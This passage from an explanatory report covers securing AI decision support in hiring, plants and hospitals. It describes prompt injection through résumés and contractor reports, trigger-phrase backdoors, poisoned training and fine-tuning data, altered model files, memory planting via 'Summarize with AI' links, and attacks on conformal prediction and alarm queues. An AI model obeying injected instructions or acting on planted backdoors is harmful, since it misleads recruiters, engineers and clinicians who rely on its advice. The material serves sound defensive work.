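The newest models are much harder to attack, according to their developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect attacks the model resisted in an internal test rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, so failures fell from about 38 per thousand to about 2. Anthropic reports that attackers on the Gray Swan test succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 16.5 per cent of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another developer in that comparison.

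The Gray Swan test uses a fixed list of 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic also ran tests with attackers who refine their methods. The table shows how many scenarios the attacker succeeded in at least once when the models used extended reasoning.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5 with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
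| Writing software | 200 | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks delivered through the screen succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts 78.6 per cent of the time, and 57.1 per cent of the time even with safeguards. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a software-writing test, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

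The results in the table warrant caution because Anthropic tested its own models. In the software-writing test, it also tuned the attacker on earlier models before using it on Opus 5, and an attacker tuned on Opus 5 itself might have done better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* has an optimistic title, but it also cites OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved.

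A résumé company may not be using any of these models, because suppliers often choose smaller, cheaper ones for routine summaries. Those can be much less resistant to attack. On the Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna within 15 attempts 43.9 per cent of the time, more than twice the rate for the larger Sol model. The contract should name the model that writes the summaries and require the supplier to report any change.

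### Protecting actions is easier than protecting advice

Because no model resists every injection, security engineers try to limit what an injected model can do. One design uses two models. The model that reads untrusted text has no tools, so it can't send email or change records. The other can act, but it plans the work from the user's request and never reads the untrusted text. David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. He credits this rule to an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

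These designs prevent unauthorised actions well, and every system that can act should have them. But the résumé model and the generator model with read-only access can mislead people without any tool, because their authorised task is to inform them. The perfect browsing score in the table depends partly on a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and a slanted summary involves no action to block.

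Output filters are reliable only when the text they must block can be specified in advance. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from models protected in nine different ways. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary software, which checked each reply before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks because the secrets were known in advance and the software could search for them. A filter can't search for an undeserved "strong candidate" rating in the same way, because the same words may be accurate for another applicant. Rule checks can still catch some recommendations that are wrong whatever the document says, such as thalidomide in pregnancy.

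The rule about privileges is still useful for advice if the company applies it to credibility as well as tools. An applicant may make claims about himself, but he may not speak for the employer. A summary of his résumé should therefore carry no more weight than the résumé itself. The screen could label the summary "from the applicant's file" and show it apart from facts the company has verified. The company should also process each résumé separately, because if the model compares 20 résumés in one input, an instruction in one can lower the ratings of the other 19.

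### Three ways to check the advice itself

**Structured extraction.** The model fills in a fixed form instead of writing a free summary, with fields such as years of experience, highest degree and welding certificate. It must quote a supporting passage for each entry. Ordinary software then checks that the entry is of an allowed kind and that the quoted words appear in the visible résumé. A separate program calculates the score using only the form.

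An attacker can then do much less, because six yes-or-no fields allow only 64 different results, and none of them can contain praise or an instruction to another model. If an injection makes the model enter a degree that the résumé doesn't mention, the check finds no supporting quotation. A false claim stated openly in the résumé will still pass, but the company can check it with the university, as with any ordinary lie.

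Omissions are harder to catch. If a contractor's report contains an instruction to ignore bearing noise, the model may enter "no defects found", and no quotation can prove that a 60-page report mentions no defects. Whenever the model makes that entry, the plant can use ordinary software to search the report for words such as "noise", "wear" and "crack", and have an engineer read the passages it finds.

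**Comparing advice with and without a document.** Suppose a language model reads five documents about the generator and rates the urgency of repair, s, from 0 to 10. The influence of document d is

Δ_d = s(all documents) − s(all documents except d)

If the rating is 3 with all five documents and 8 without the contractor's report, the report's influence is −5. If removing any other document changes the rating by no more than 1, the engineer knows to read the contractor's report first. Because models can answer differently each time, the software should run each version several times and compare the averages. Running six versions five times each makes 30 runs, which takes little computation for one generator but a lot for 2,000 applicants.

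An honest document can also have a large influence. If the contractor opened the bearing and found it sound, the report should lower the rating. An attack can escape the test if the contractor puts the same instruction in both the report and the covering letter. Removing only one of them leaves the rating at 3, so each seems to have no influence. The software should therefore remove everything from the same party at once, which requires a reliable record of who supplied each document.

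Removing a résumé leaves nothing to assess, so the company can instead compare a summary of the full file with a summary of its visible text, or remove one section at a time. If a candidate is rated excellent with the "Interests" section and average without it, the recruiter should read that section.

There is little direct evidence on how well such comparisons protect advice. The nearest tested method is the one above that reruns a task without the user's request, but it looks for suspicious actions. Its weakness against adaptive attackers is a reason to use comparisons to choose what to read, not to approve advice automatically. Comparisons also won't expose a planted reference document if every other document the model consults repeats the same false content.

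A person who reads the original document isn't bound by instructions addressed to the model, and may notice both those instructions and what the summary left out. The software can help by linking each statement to its source, but the reader still needs to look beyond the linked passages, because an injected instruction can affect which passages the model chooses.

Staff can't reread a 300-page patient record for every decision, so a hospital can use ordinary software, rather than the model, to show the facts that are most dangerous to miss. For example, the software can copy the allergy list directly from the patient database and display it beside the model's summary, so hidden instructions in a referral letter can't remove a penicillin allergy from the screen. This works only for facts that staff have already entered in the database.

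The safest choice for this company is probably to drop the three-line summaries. At 30 seconds each, reading all 2,000 would take the recruiter nearly 17 of her 20 hours, spent on text that applicants may have influenced, and leave time to read only about 33 résumés in full. With structured extraction feeding the ranking, she could spend all 20 hours on 200 original résumés, including the random sample of low-ranked ones.

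## Protecting training data, reference libraries and feedback

In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes data the system uses repeatedly, which can corrupt the advice on every later case of the same kind. A false sensor reading or a doctored résumé corrupts the advice on only one case. The attacker may poison the data months before an affected case arrives.

One of the four main routes is fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job.

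| Route | Who has access | How long the effect lasts | How it might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose web pages a developer collects; staff who enter or label records | Until the developer trains a new model without the false data | More wrong answers on some subjects, often with normal test scores |
| Fine-tuning data or the model file | Contractors who write examples; anyone who stores or distributes the file | Until the organisation installs a clean version | Wrong answers on one task, or only after a secret phrase |
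| Reference library or an assistant's stored memory | Anyone who can add a page; anyone whose link a user clicks | Until someone deletes the entry | Answers that rely on an unfamiliar source |
| Outcomes used for retraining | Staff and contractors who record results | Through every retraining that uses the false records | A slow change in what triggers a warning |

### False medical facts in training data

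Developers train language models largely on text from the web, where anyone can publish. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how planted misinformation affects a model's medical answers. They altered copies of The Pile, a public collection of training text. According to the technology news site TechSpot, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, used GPT-3.5 to write convincing false articles, and replaced 0.5 or 1 per cent of the relevant text in one of these fields. The resulting models gave more false answers on the chosen topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

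When the researchers then reduced misinformation to only 0.001 per cent of the training tokens, harmful answers still rose by 4.8 per cent, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 review. TechSpot reports that over 7 per cent of answers at this level contained incorrect information, but that figure includes mistakes the model would have made anyway. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests, so a hospital can't treat a good score as evidence that a model is clean. Changing the prompts and training the models further on instructions didn't repair them.

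The researchers estimated that false text making up the same share of LLaMA 2's 2 trillion training tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100 to generate. Getting the articles into the data is harder, because they have to be online when the developer collects pages and then survive any filtering. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the study's senior researcher works, describes hiding false articles in the invisible code of web pages. One example was a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

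Alber and colleagues also built software that checks the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The software picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks up whether the graph supports what the answer says about them. It caught 91.9 per cent of harmful content, and about one in five of its flags was a false alarm. False alarms would make up a larger share of flags in a clinic where harmful answers were rarer than in the test.

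The graph also needs protection, because developers often build these graphs from published papers. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues) investigated whether an attacker could use a language model to corrupt these graphs. If a false relationship enters the graph, the matching false claim will pass the check. A hospital should therefore use a fixed, dated copy and review changes before accepting them.

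### How many documents a backdoor needs

The estimate of 40,000 articles assumes that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that this assumption does not hold for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a secret phrase.

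Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it. The largest models were no better protected, even though they were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training data.

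Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, a partly trained model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, researchers fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

A doctor who gets gibberish or German knows that something is wrong, so these attacks would disrupt the system more than they would deceive its users. An attacker targeting a power plant would want plausible but wrong advice, such as a model reporting that a worn bearing is in good condition whenever a certain contractor's name appears in the report. Souly and colleagues didn't test this kind of attack, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. They also didn't test whether a backdoor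 survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, though further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

Defenders shouldn't count on a large dataset to dilute an attack. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which 50 hospitals pool their records to train one model. If one hospital contributes 250 poisoned records among 20,000 genuine ones, the poisoned records make up 0.025 per cent of the pool, a share the paper describes as invisible to statistical checks. The scenario wasn't tested in an experiment, and the number of poisoned records needed may differ between kinds of model. But the same records make up over 1 per cent of that hospital's own contribution, about 50 times their share of the pool, so it makes sense to check each contributor's data before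 combining them. The attacker could be a radiology technician, a laboratory worker or a data analyst, all of whom handle such records in their jobs.

### Poisoned fine-tuning and altered model files

A hospital that fine-tunes a model, or buys a fine-tuned one, depends on a much smaller set of examples. Yang and colleagues, whose prompt attacks changed models' advice on vaccines and drugs, also tested attacks through fine-tuning. They used GPT-4 to write a normal and a harmful response to each of 1,200 hospital patient notes, then fine-tuned models using 1,000 of the notes. They tested the models on the other 200 with ordinary questions. In the drug test, the dangerous pair was ibuprofen and warfarin, which together raise the risk of bleeding.

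| Model | Recommends vaccine: clean training | Recommends vaccine: poisoned training | Recommends dangerous drug pair: clean training | Recommends dangerous drug pair: poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 20.4% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% | 12.9% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 88.6% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 74.1% |

PMC-Llama had largely escaped the prompt attack, but it didn't escape this one.

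General medical exams were again of little use for detecting the poisoning. GPT-4o's scores after poisoned fine-tuning were mostly within four points of those after clean fine-tuning, and some were higher, although the model poisoned on drugs lost 6.5 points on one of three exams. A hospital could easily have detected these attacks by running a few dozen of its own notes through the model and counting how often it recommended the vaccine, because the poisoned models gave corrupted answers to ordinary questions. This test would miss a backdoor unless the notes happened to contain the trigger.

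The harmful advice became more common as the share of poisoned examples grew, and for some tasks it kept increasing until about three-quarters of the examples were poisoned. This seems to conflict with the finding that a small, fixed number of poisoned examples is enough. The likely explanation is that without a trigger, every clean example trains the model to do the opposite of what the attacker wants, whereas with a trigger, the clean and poisoned examples don't contradict each other. An attacker who wants to slant all of a model's advice may therefore have to control much of the fine-tuning data, as a contractor who writes all of it would.

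Yang and colleagues found that a poisoned model's fine-tuned weights tended to be larger than a clean model's, but this helps detect poisoning only if a clean model is available for comparison. Rewording the questions reduced the attack's success on GPT-4o by an average of 43 per cent. When the attacker also used reworded questions in the poisoned training, the reduction was only 10 per cent on GPT-4o, and there was no reduction on Llama-3.3.

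An attacker who can write to the model file can plant false information without access to the training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) describes planting false medical facts by changing 1.1 per cent of a model's weights. The researchers confirmed the method on 1,025 false facts, and the model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks. An attacker could alter a copy of a well-known model this way and offer it for download under a similar name.

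### False pages in a library, false memories in an assistant

An attacker who can add a page to a plant's reference library can change its advice the same day. Suppose the library has 10,000 passages. When an operator asks a question, the software compares its meaning with that of each passage and gives the language model the five closest. The attacker adds a page saying that vibration of 9 millimetres per second is normal after an overhaul. The chance that it corrupts the answer is

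P(wrong advice) = P(page retrieved) × P(model relies on it, given retrieval)

The attacker can raise the first factor by using the words operators normally use in their questions. He can raise the second by making the page look like a manufacturer's bulletin, or by adding three versions of it, which could take three of the five places. One page is 0.01 per cent of the library, but it may be a fifth of the text the model receives before answering.

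*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) recommends checking the source of retrieved content. It also argues that, in systems already using retrieval, instructions hidden in documents are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. The same reasoning applies to false pages without instructions, which are easier to plant than a backdoor and let the attacker control a particular answer precisely. A hospital or plant also has much more control over the security of its own library than over that of the training data for a model it rents.

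Some assistants also store notes about a user and draw on them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies exploiting this through web buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The button opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in, both to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that note, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

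Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in emails and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, including health and finance businesses and one security vendor. All were real businesses promoting themselves. Free software makes the buttons easy to build. The researchers counted only attempts, so their figures do not show how much advice has changed. They note that the effect varies between assistants and that, in several cases, they could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported.

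A plant engineer who clicked such a button on a bearing supplier's website might later get slanted advice on which bearing to buy. A colleague who hadn't clicked it wouldn't, so comparing their answers to the same question could expose the problem. Microsoft advises users to review stored memories and delete any they don't recognise, and tells security teams to search for links to assistants that contain words such as "remember" and "trusted source". It also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. Asking again with memory switched off is a better test, because an assistant can produce a plausible reason for almost any recommendation. For decision support, the simplest solution is to keep memory off permanently.

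### Outcomes that train the next model

When a model retrains on recorded outcomes, as in both of NIST's use cases, whoever records those outcomes has some control over the next version.

Suppose a water company has several thousand pumps, and a model warns when it estimates at least a 40 per cent chance that a pump has a fault. The true chance of a fault, in per cent, is ten times the pump's vibration in millimetres per second, so warnings should start at 4.0 mm/s. Each month, a contractor inspects every pump with a warning and reports either a fault or "no fault found". The contractor works for a fixed fee and has to repair any fault it reports, so it gains by reporting fewer faults.

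There are 40 pumps in each half-millimetre band from 4 to 10, and the pattern is the same every month. The model retrains monthly on the latest reports. For simplicity, we assume that it stops warning about the lowest band if fewer than 16 of the 40 reports from that band record a fault. The contractor lies only about that band, and no more often than it needs to stop the warnings.

| Month | Warnings start at | Reports | True faults in lowest band | Faults hidden | Faults reported | Next month's warnings start at |
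|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 480 | 17 | 2 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 440 | 19 | 4 | 15 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 400 | 21 | 6 | 15 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 360 | 23 | 8 | 15 | 6.0 |

In four months, the contractor falsifies 20 of 1,680 reports, or 1.2 per cent. The company then gets no warning about 160 pumps a month, half of which have faults. The contractor can now stop lying, because nobody inspects pumps below 6.0 and no new reports will correct the old ones. Some of those pumps will break down, but the breakdowns will correct the model only if the company adds them to the training data and has someone other than the contractor record them.

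Real retraining adjusts many parameters at once, and random variation makes the drift less regular. The gap in the evidence still exists, however, and is wider in hiring because an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. If a manager unfairly gives poor ratings to recruits from one college, the model ranks that college's later graduates lower, so the company hires fewer of them and has fewer good results to correct the mistake.

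The water company can have its own engineers re-inspect a random tenth of the pumps marked "no fault found". This has only a 19 per cent chance of catching at least one false report in the first month, but an 88 per cent chance over the four months. The engineers should also inspect some pumps below the warning level, since no other inspections cover them.

### Seven safeguards, in order

1. Record the origin of every training record, library page and reported outcome, including who added it and when. This only limits damage, but after finding one false record, investigators need it to find the others from the same source.

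2. Sign datasets and model files, as a hospital scanner can sign its images, and have the buyer's software refuse any file that has changed. This prevents tampering after signing, but the data may have been false already. NIST's outline lists related controls for possible inclusion, covering authentic components and automatic responses when an integrity check fails.

3. Restrict who can write to the library and the training records. This prevents attacks by outsiders and by most staff. The account that answers questions needs only to read the library, and nobody should be able to approve a page they submitted.

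4. Review new sources before the system uses them. This can detect a false page, and prevents harm if the reviewer finds it in time. The reviewer should compare safety limits and drug doses with a copy obtained directly from the manufacturer. If a plant can't review every page, it should start with those that change a number.

5. Keep a protected test set outside the retraining loop, with outcomes verified by people who don't supply the training data. This detects poisoning that affects ordinary cases. Suppose the water company's own engineers inspected 480 pumps with the original mix of vibration levels and found 336 faults. Retraining would make the model miss 5 per cent of these after the first month, 11 per cent after the second and 24 per cent after the fourth. If the company allowed a loss of 7 percentage points from one month to the next, every update would pass. Compared with the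 original model, the second update would fail.

6. Release changes in stages, which can detect errors and limits the damage from those it misses. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes hospitals that first run a new model beside the old one, logging its answers without showing them to staff. They then release it gradually and return to the old version automatically if its performance drops. NIST also lists separate test environments as a possible control. A backdoor can pass through all these stages if the trigger never appears.

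7. Keep earlier versions of the model, data and library, and practise restoring them. Rollback only limits damage, and it has to go back far enough. If the water company discovers the fraud in the fifth month and restores the previous month's model, warnings will start at 5.5 instead of 4.0. It needs the original model, and it must remove the 20 false reports before retraining. After deleting a false library page, a hospital also needs a log of which answers used it, so that staff can review the decisions that followed.

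An organisation with little money should probably start by restricting write permissions and keeping a protected test set, because both are cheap and need little help from a supplier.

### What a buyer can't verify

A hospital that rents a language model over the internet sees only the model's answers. It can't inspect the training data or the weights, and it may not know when the supplier changes the model. A hospital that has the model file can check its signature, but this proves only that the supplier signed that file, and the supplier may not know what is in its own training data.

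Testing can't prove that a model has no backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models behaved normally when given a phrase similar but not identical to the secret trigger phrase, so a tester who came close to it would have seen nothing unusual.

Besides notice of changes, the buyer can ask for a fixed model version, a period in which the old version stays available, and a list of the sources and contractors used in any fine-tuning. The buyer has to trust the supplier for most of this, so it should also test the model on its own cases before each change.

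A plant that trains a small model to predict failures from its own repair records can at least check those records against invoices and replaced parts. This is a good reason to let that model produce the generator warning, and to use a rented language model only to find the relevant page of the manual.

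## Catching unreliable advice before it is shown

Attackers can exploit errors that a decision support system makes even when nobody has tampered with it. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 machines a 2 per cent chance of failing this month, and 20 of them fail. The model looks accurate, but 15 of the failures are among the 50 machines with a new type of bearing that didn't appear in the training data, so the true failure rate for those machines is 30 per cent. A saboteur who knows this can damage one of them without touching the plant's network, and there is a good chance that the system will give no warning.

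Attackers can also exploit fabrications. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five language models that recommend software packages to programmers. Between 3.6 per cent (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0 per cent (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned did not exist. An attacker can publish malicious software under a name that models often invent and wait for programmers to install it.

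### Fabricated facts

Researchers usually call a fabricated output a hallucination. Published rates vary enormously, mainly because researchers set different tasks and count different things as errors.

*RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models on 200 handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics. Each model read every prescription three times and filled in a form. It had to work out each drug's active ingredient from the brand name and copy everything else from the page.

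| Model | Blank fields it filled in anyway | Hard-to-read fields it skipped | Invented drugs or wrong ingredients per 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 7.4% | 22.2% | 100 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8.7% | 24.2% | 74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.1% | 19.4% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.7% | 19.9% | 92 |

Most of the errors in the last column were wrong ingredients for real drugs. The two models that made up the fewest entries for blank fields also skipped the most fields that a person could read, so a buyer may have to choose between a model that guesses and one that omits information. The benchmark comes from a company, Zstate AI, and its 200 prescriptions are too few for a firm ranking.

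Models have more room for error when they write freely. In *HalluCXR* (2026), an automatic keyword check flagged hallucinations in 71 per cent of the chest X-ray readings by both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash.

Planting a false detail in a case resembles an attack. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail. One such detail was a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info*. Six models elaborated on the false detail between 50 and 82 per cent of the time. A cautionary prompt cut the average from 66 to 44 per cent, and GPT-4o's rate from 53 to 23 per cent. Turning off the models' randomness made no significant difference.

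*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on a planted false detail in 65 per cent of runs, but in under 8 per cent with a cautionary prompt. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without the prompt and better with it. Such a prompt takes almost no effort to add, so every system should have one. But the tests didn't include an attacker who reworded the false detail to get past the caution.

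Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MHB*, built a larger set of 4,695 medical traps, which physicians checked. One trap asks how a non-existent tumour index should guide treatment. Another language model graded the answers, and error rates ranged from 29.1 per cent for Claude-4-Sonnet to 59.0 per cent for the worst model.

Many hallucinations would not change a decision. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 orthodontic questions to five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o, in May and June 2026. About 90 per cent of the 500 answers contained a hallucination under the broadest definition, usually a citation that the software couldn't verify. The researchers judged that only 13 per cent contained an error that could alter treatment.

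Those serious errors appeared in 60 of 225 answers to questions with a planted falsehood, and in 5 of 275 answers to the other questions. Part of this gap comes from the scoring rules, under which invented treatment protocols, the most common serious error, counted only when the question contained a falsehood. A buyer should still ask a supplier how often errors would change a decision, and how often they would do so when the case contains a false detail, because a general hallucination rate shows neither.

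### Calibration and abstention

A predictive model is calibrated if its scores match how often the event happens:

P(failure | score = p) = p

If a model's scores are accurate, 83 per cent of the generators that score 0.83 will fail. To check this, the plant groups past cases by score and counts the failures in each group, using only cases the model was not trained on. If 60 out of 100 generators with scores around 0.8 failed, the model is overconfident, and the software can correct this by showing 0.6 instead.

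Calibration describes an average, so a well-calibrated model can still be unreliable for some groups of cases. The model that gave 1,000 machines a 2 per cent chance of failure was perfectly calibrated at that score, yet badly wrong about the new bearings. The plant should list the machine types and operating conditions that the training data covered, and use ordinary software to flag any case outside them. The model's own score is a poor substitute for this list because it can indicate high confidence even for a case unlike any in the training data.

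Abstention means withholding advice when the system is too unsure, and sending the case to a person. Let p be the probability that the advice is right, C the cost of wrong advice, and R the cost of a person's review. If the reviewer always gets the case right, the system should abstain whenever

(1 − p) × C > R

If wrong advice costs 50 times as much as a review, the system should give advice only when the estimated probability that it is correct is at least 0.98. This rule depends on good calibration. If an overconfident model outputs 0.98 when the true probability is 0.90, the system will show advice that it should have withheld.

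The wording of a language model's answer is not a reliable guide to how likely the answer is to be wrong. Allaf and Ozcan found that, on questions with a planted falsehood, Claude Opus 4.5 expressed some doubt in 42 per cent of its answers and Llama 3.3 in only 9 per cent. Of the seven answers with wrong figures that they looked at, one was among the 57 answers that expressed doubt and six were among the 443 that didn't. Seven errors are too few to settle whether tone predicts accuracy, but they give no reason to treat a confident tone as evidence that an answer is correct.

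### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction shows a set of possible answers instead of a single one, with a guaranteed minimum chance that the right answer is in the set. It works like this:

1. Take n past cases with known answers that played no part in training.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means the model did badly.
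3. Choose an acceptable error rate, a, and rank the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score ranked (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up. For n = 99 and a = 0.1, this is 100 × 0.9, or the 90th score.
4. For a new case, score every possible answer in the same way and show those at or below the cut-off.

Suppose the 90th score is 0.65. The system then shows every answer with a probability of at least 0.35. If the model gives bearing wear a probability of 0.50, imbalance 0.38 and misalignment 0.12, the operator sees the first two.

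The guarantee is

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − a

The guarantee assumes that the new case resembles the old ones. Specifically, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. The right answer's score in the new case then has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to 100, and so at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) points out that this holds however good or bad the model is. A poor model produces longer lists. The guarantee is an average over all cases, so the system could still be wrong far more than 10 per cent of the time about machines with the new bearing.

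Deliberate manipulation breaks the assumption, because an attacker alters or selects the new case so that its right answer scores worse than the right answers did in past cases, and its rank is no longer random. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski show that changes too small to see in an image can drastically reduce how often the set contains the right answer. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes another possible attack, which leaves the right answer in the set but adds so many others that the set is useless. If the system sends long lists to a person, this attack also fills that person's queue.

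Language models have the same weakness. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, set the cut-off while open models answered multiple-choice questions without added text. When they then added text that unanimously supported a wrong answer, the share of sets containing the right answer fell from 90 to 74 per cent. An attacker who didn't know the right answers and targeted only the tenth of questions where the system was least confident cut the share on those questions from 92 to 52 per cent. The overall share fell only from 90 to 86 per cent, so someone monitoring the average might not notice.

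Some systems send a case to a person only when the set of possible answers contains more than one. Hu and Su tested this rule on questions where the manipulation had changed the model's top answer from right to wrong. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, the set contained only the attacker's answer for 71 per cent of these questions, so no person would have reviewed them.

Researchers have developed stronger versions that allow for some manipulation. One approach assumes a maximum size for the attacker's change and includes every answer that might have qualified before the change. This restores the guarantee within that limit but makes the sets larger. Earlier methods needed about 10,000 noisy copies of each image to keep the sets reasonably small, while Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's method needed about 150. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial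 Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) instead attacked past cases and used them to set the cut-off, which kept the error rate near its target over a range of attack strengths. Neither approach covers an intruder who swaps two patients' records, and the robustness certificates described earlier do not either.

### Why most alarms can be false

A warning system can have good accuracy figures and still give mostly false alarms. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines, of which 100 are faulty. Its model detects 90 per cent of the faults and gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of the healthy machines. That makes 90 true alarms and 9,900 × 0.05 = 495 false ones. With b for the share of machines that are faulty, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate,

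P(fault | alarm) = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.15

Only about 15 per cent of the alarms are real, because healthy machines outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1. For this reason, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plant operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives. They also warn that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further human error.

If each alarm takes 20 minutes to check, the 585 alarms take 195 hours. A maintenance team with 60 hours can check 180 of them. If it picks them at random, it will find about 28 of the 100 faults, although the model detected 90.

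Raising the alarm threshold leads to fewer false alarms but more missed faults. The first row below repeats the example above, and the other two use invented but plausible rates.

| Threshold | Faults detected | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Time to check all alarms | Faults found in 60 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% | 195 hours | 28 |
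| Medium | 80 | 20 | 99 | 45% | 60 hours | 80 |
| High | 60 | 40 | 20 | 75% | 27 hours | 60 |

The medium threshold is best for this team because it produces about as many alarms as the team can check. A company where a missed fault could kill someone should keep the low threshold and pay for more inspections.

Sorting alarms by score can be better than raising the threshold. The 179 highest-scoring alarms under the low threshold are the alarms the medium threshold would give, so a team working down the list finds the same 80 faults and can continue if it has time.

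### Flooding the reviewers

An attacker who wants to hide one real alarm can bury it among false ones. Suppose he falsifies readings to add 400 false alarms to the 179 raised at the medium threshold. The team can still check only 180. If it picks them at random, each alarm has a 31 per cent chance of being checked, and the team finds about 25 faults instead of 80. If the attacker gives his false alarms the highest scores and the team works strictly from the top, it will find none. The team should therefore choose some of its checks at random.

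Software can reduce engineers' workload by grouping alarms that share a cause. If all 400 alarms come through one gateway, an engineer can take independent readings from a few of the machines before investigating the gateway. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest a statistical check for outliers in a maintenance model's predictions. A sudden rise in alarms should also alert the security team. Muting the alarms until someone finds the cause would help the attacker. Machines that could injure people need a separate queue with its own reserved staff time.

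### Fixed rules outside the model

Ordinary software can check advice against fixed rules before anyone sees it. A hospital can block advice to give a dose above a set limit or a drug that is unsafe given the patient's allergies or pregnancy. A plant can block advice to restart a generator while its bearing temperature is above the safe limit. Because the rules run outside the model, an instruction hidden in a document can't override them.

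Checking a model's answers against a fixed list works very well for catching some fabrications. SNOMED is an international dictionary of numeric codes for medical terms. According to *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), between 10.9 and 19.3 per cent of the codes that models supplied from memory did not exist. When software looked up possible codes for the models, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet each invented only one. Checking against a list of valid codes would catch every invented code, but it would miss a real code for the wrong disease.

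Numbers are also easy to check. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside system that rejects any summary with a number it can't trace to the model's input. This check catches an invented heart rate, but not a summary that describes a real heart rate of 140 as normal.

The rules depend on accurate data. An allergy rule should check the patient database rather than the model's summary, but it can still approve the wrong drug if an intruder has altered that database. Changes to the rules' limits need the same protection as changes to an alarm threshold.

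### Checking the sources

Language models often cite sources that don't exist. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found that the share of references that were fabricated ranged from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Software can look up each reference in a public database and withhold any claim whose source it can't find.

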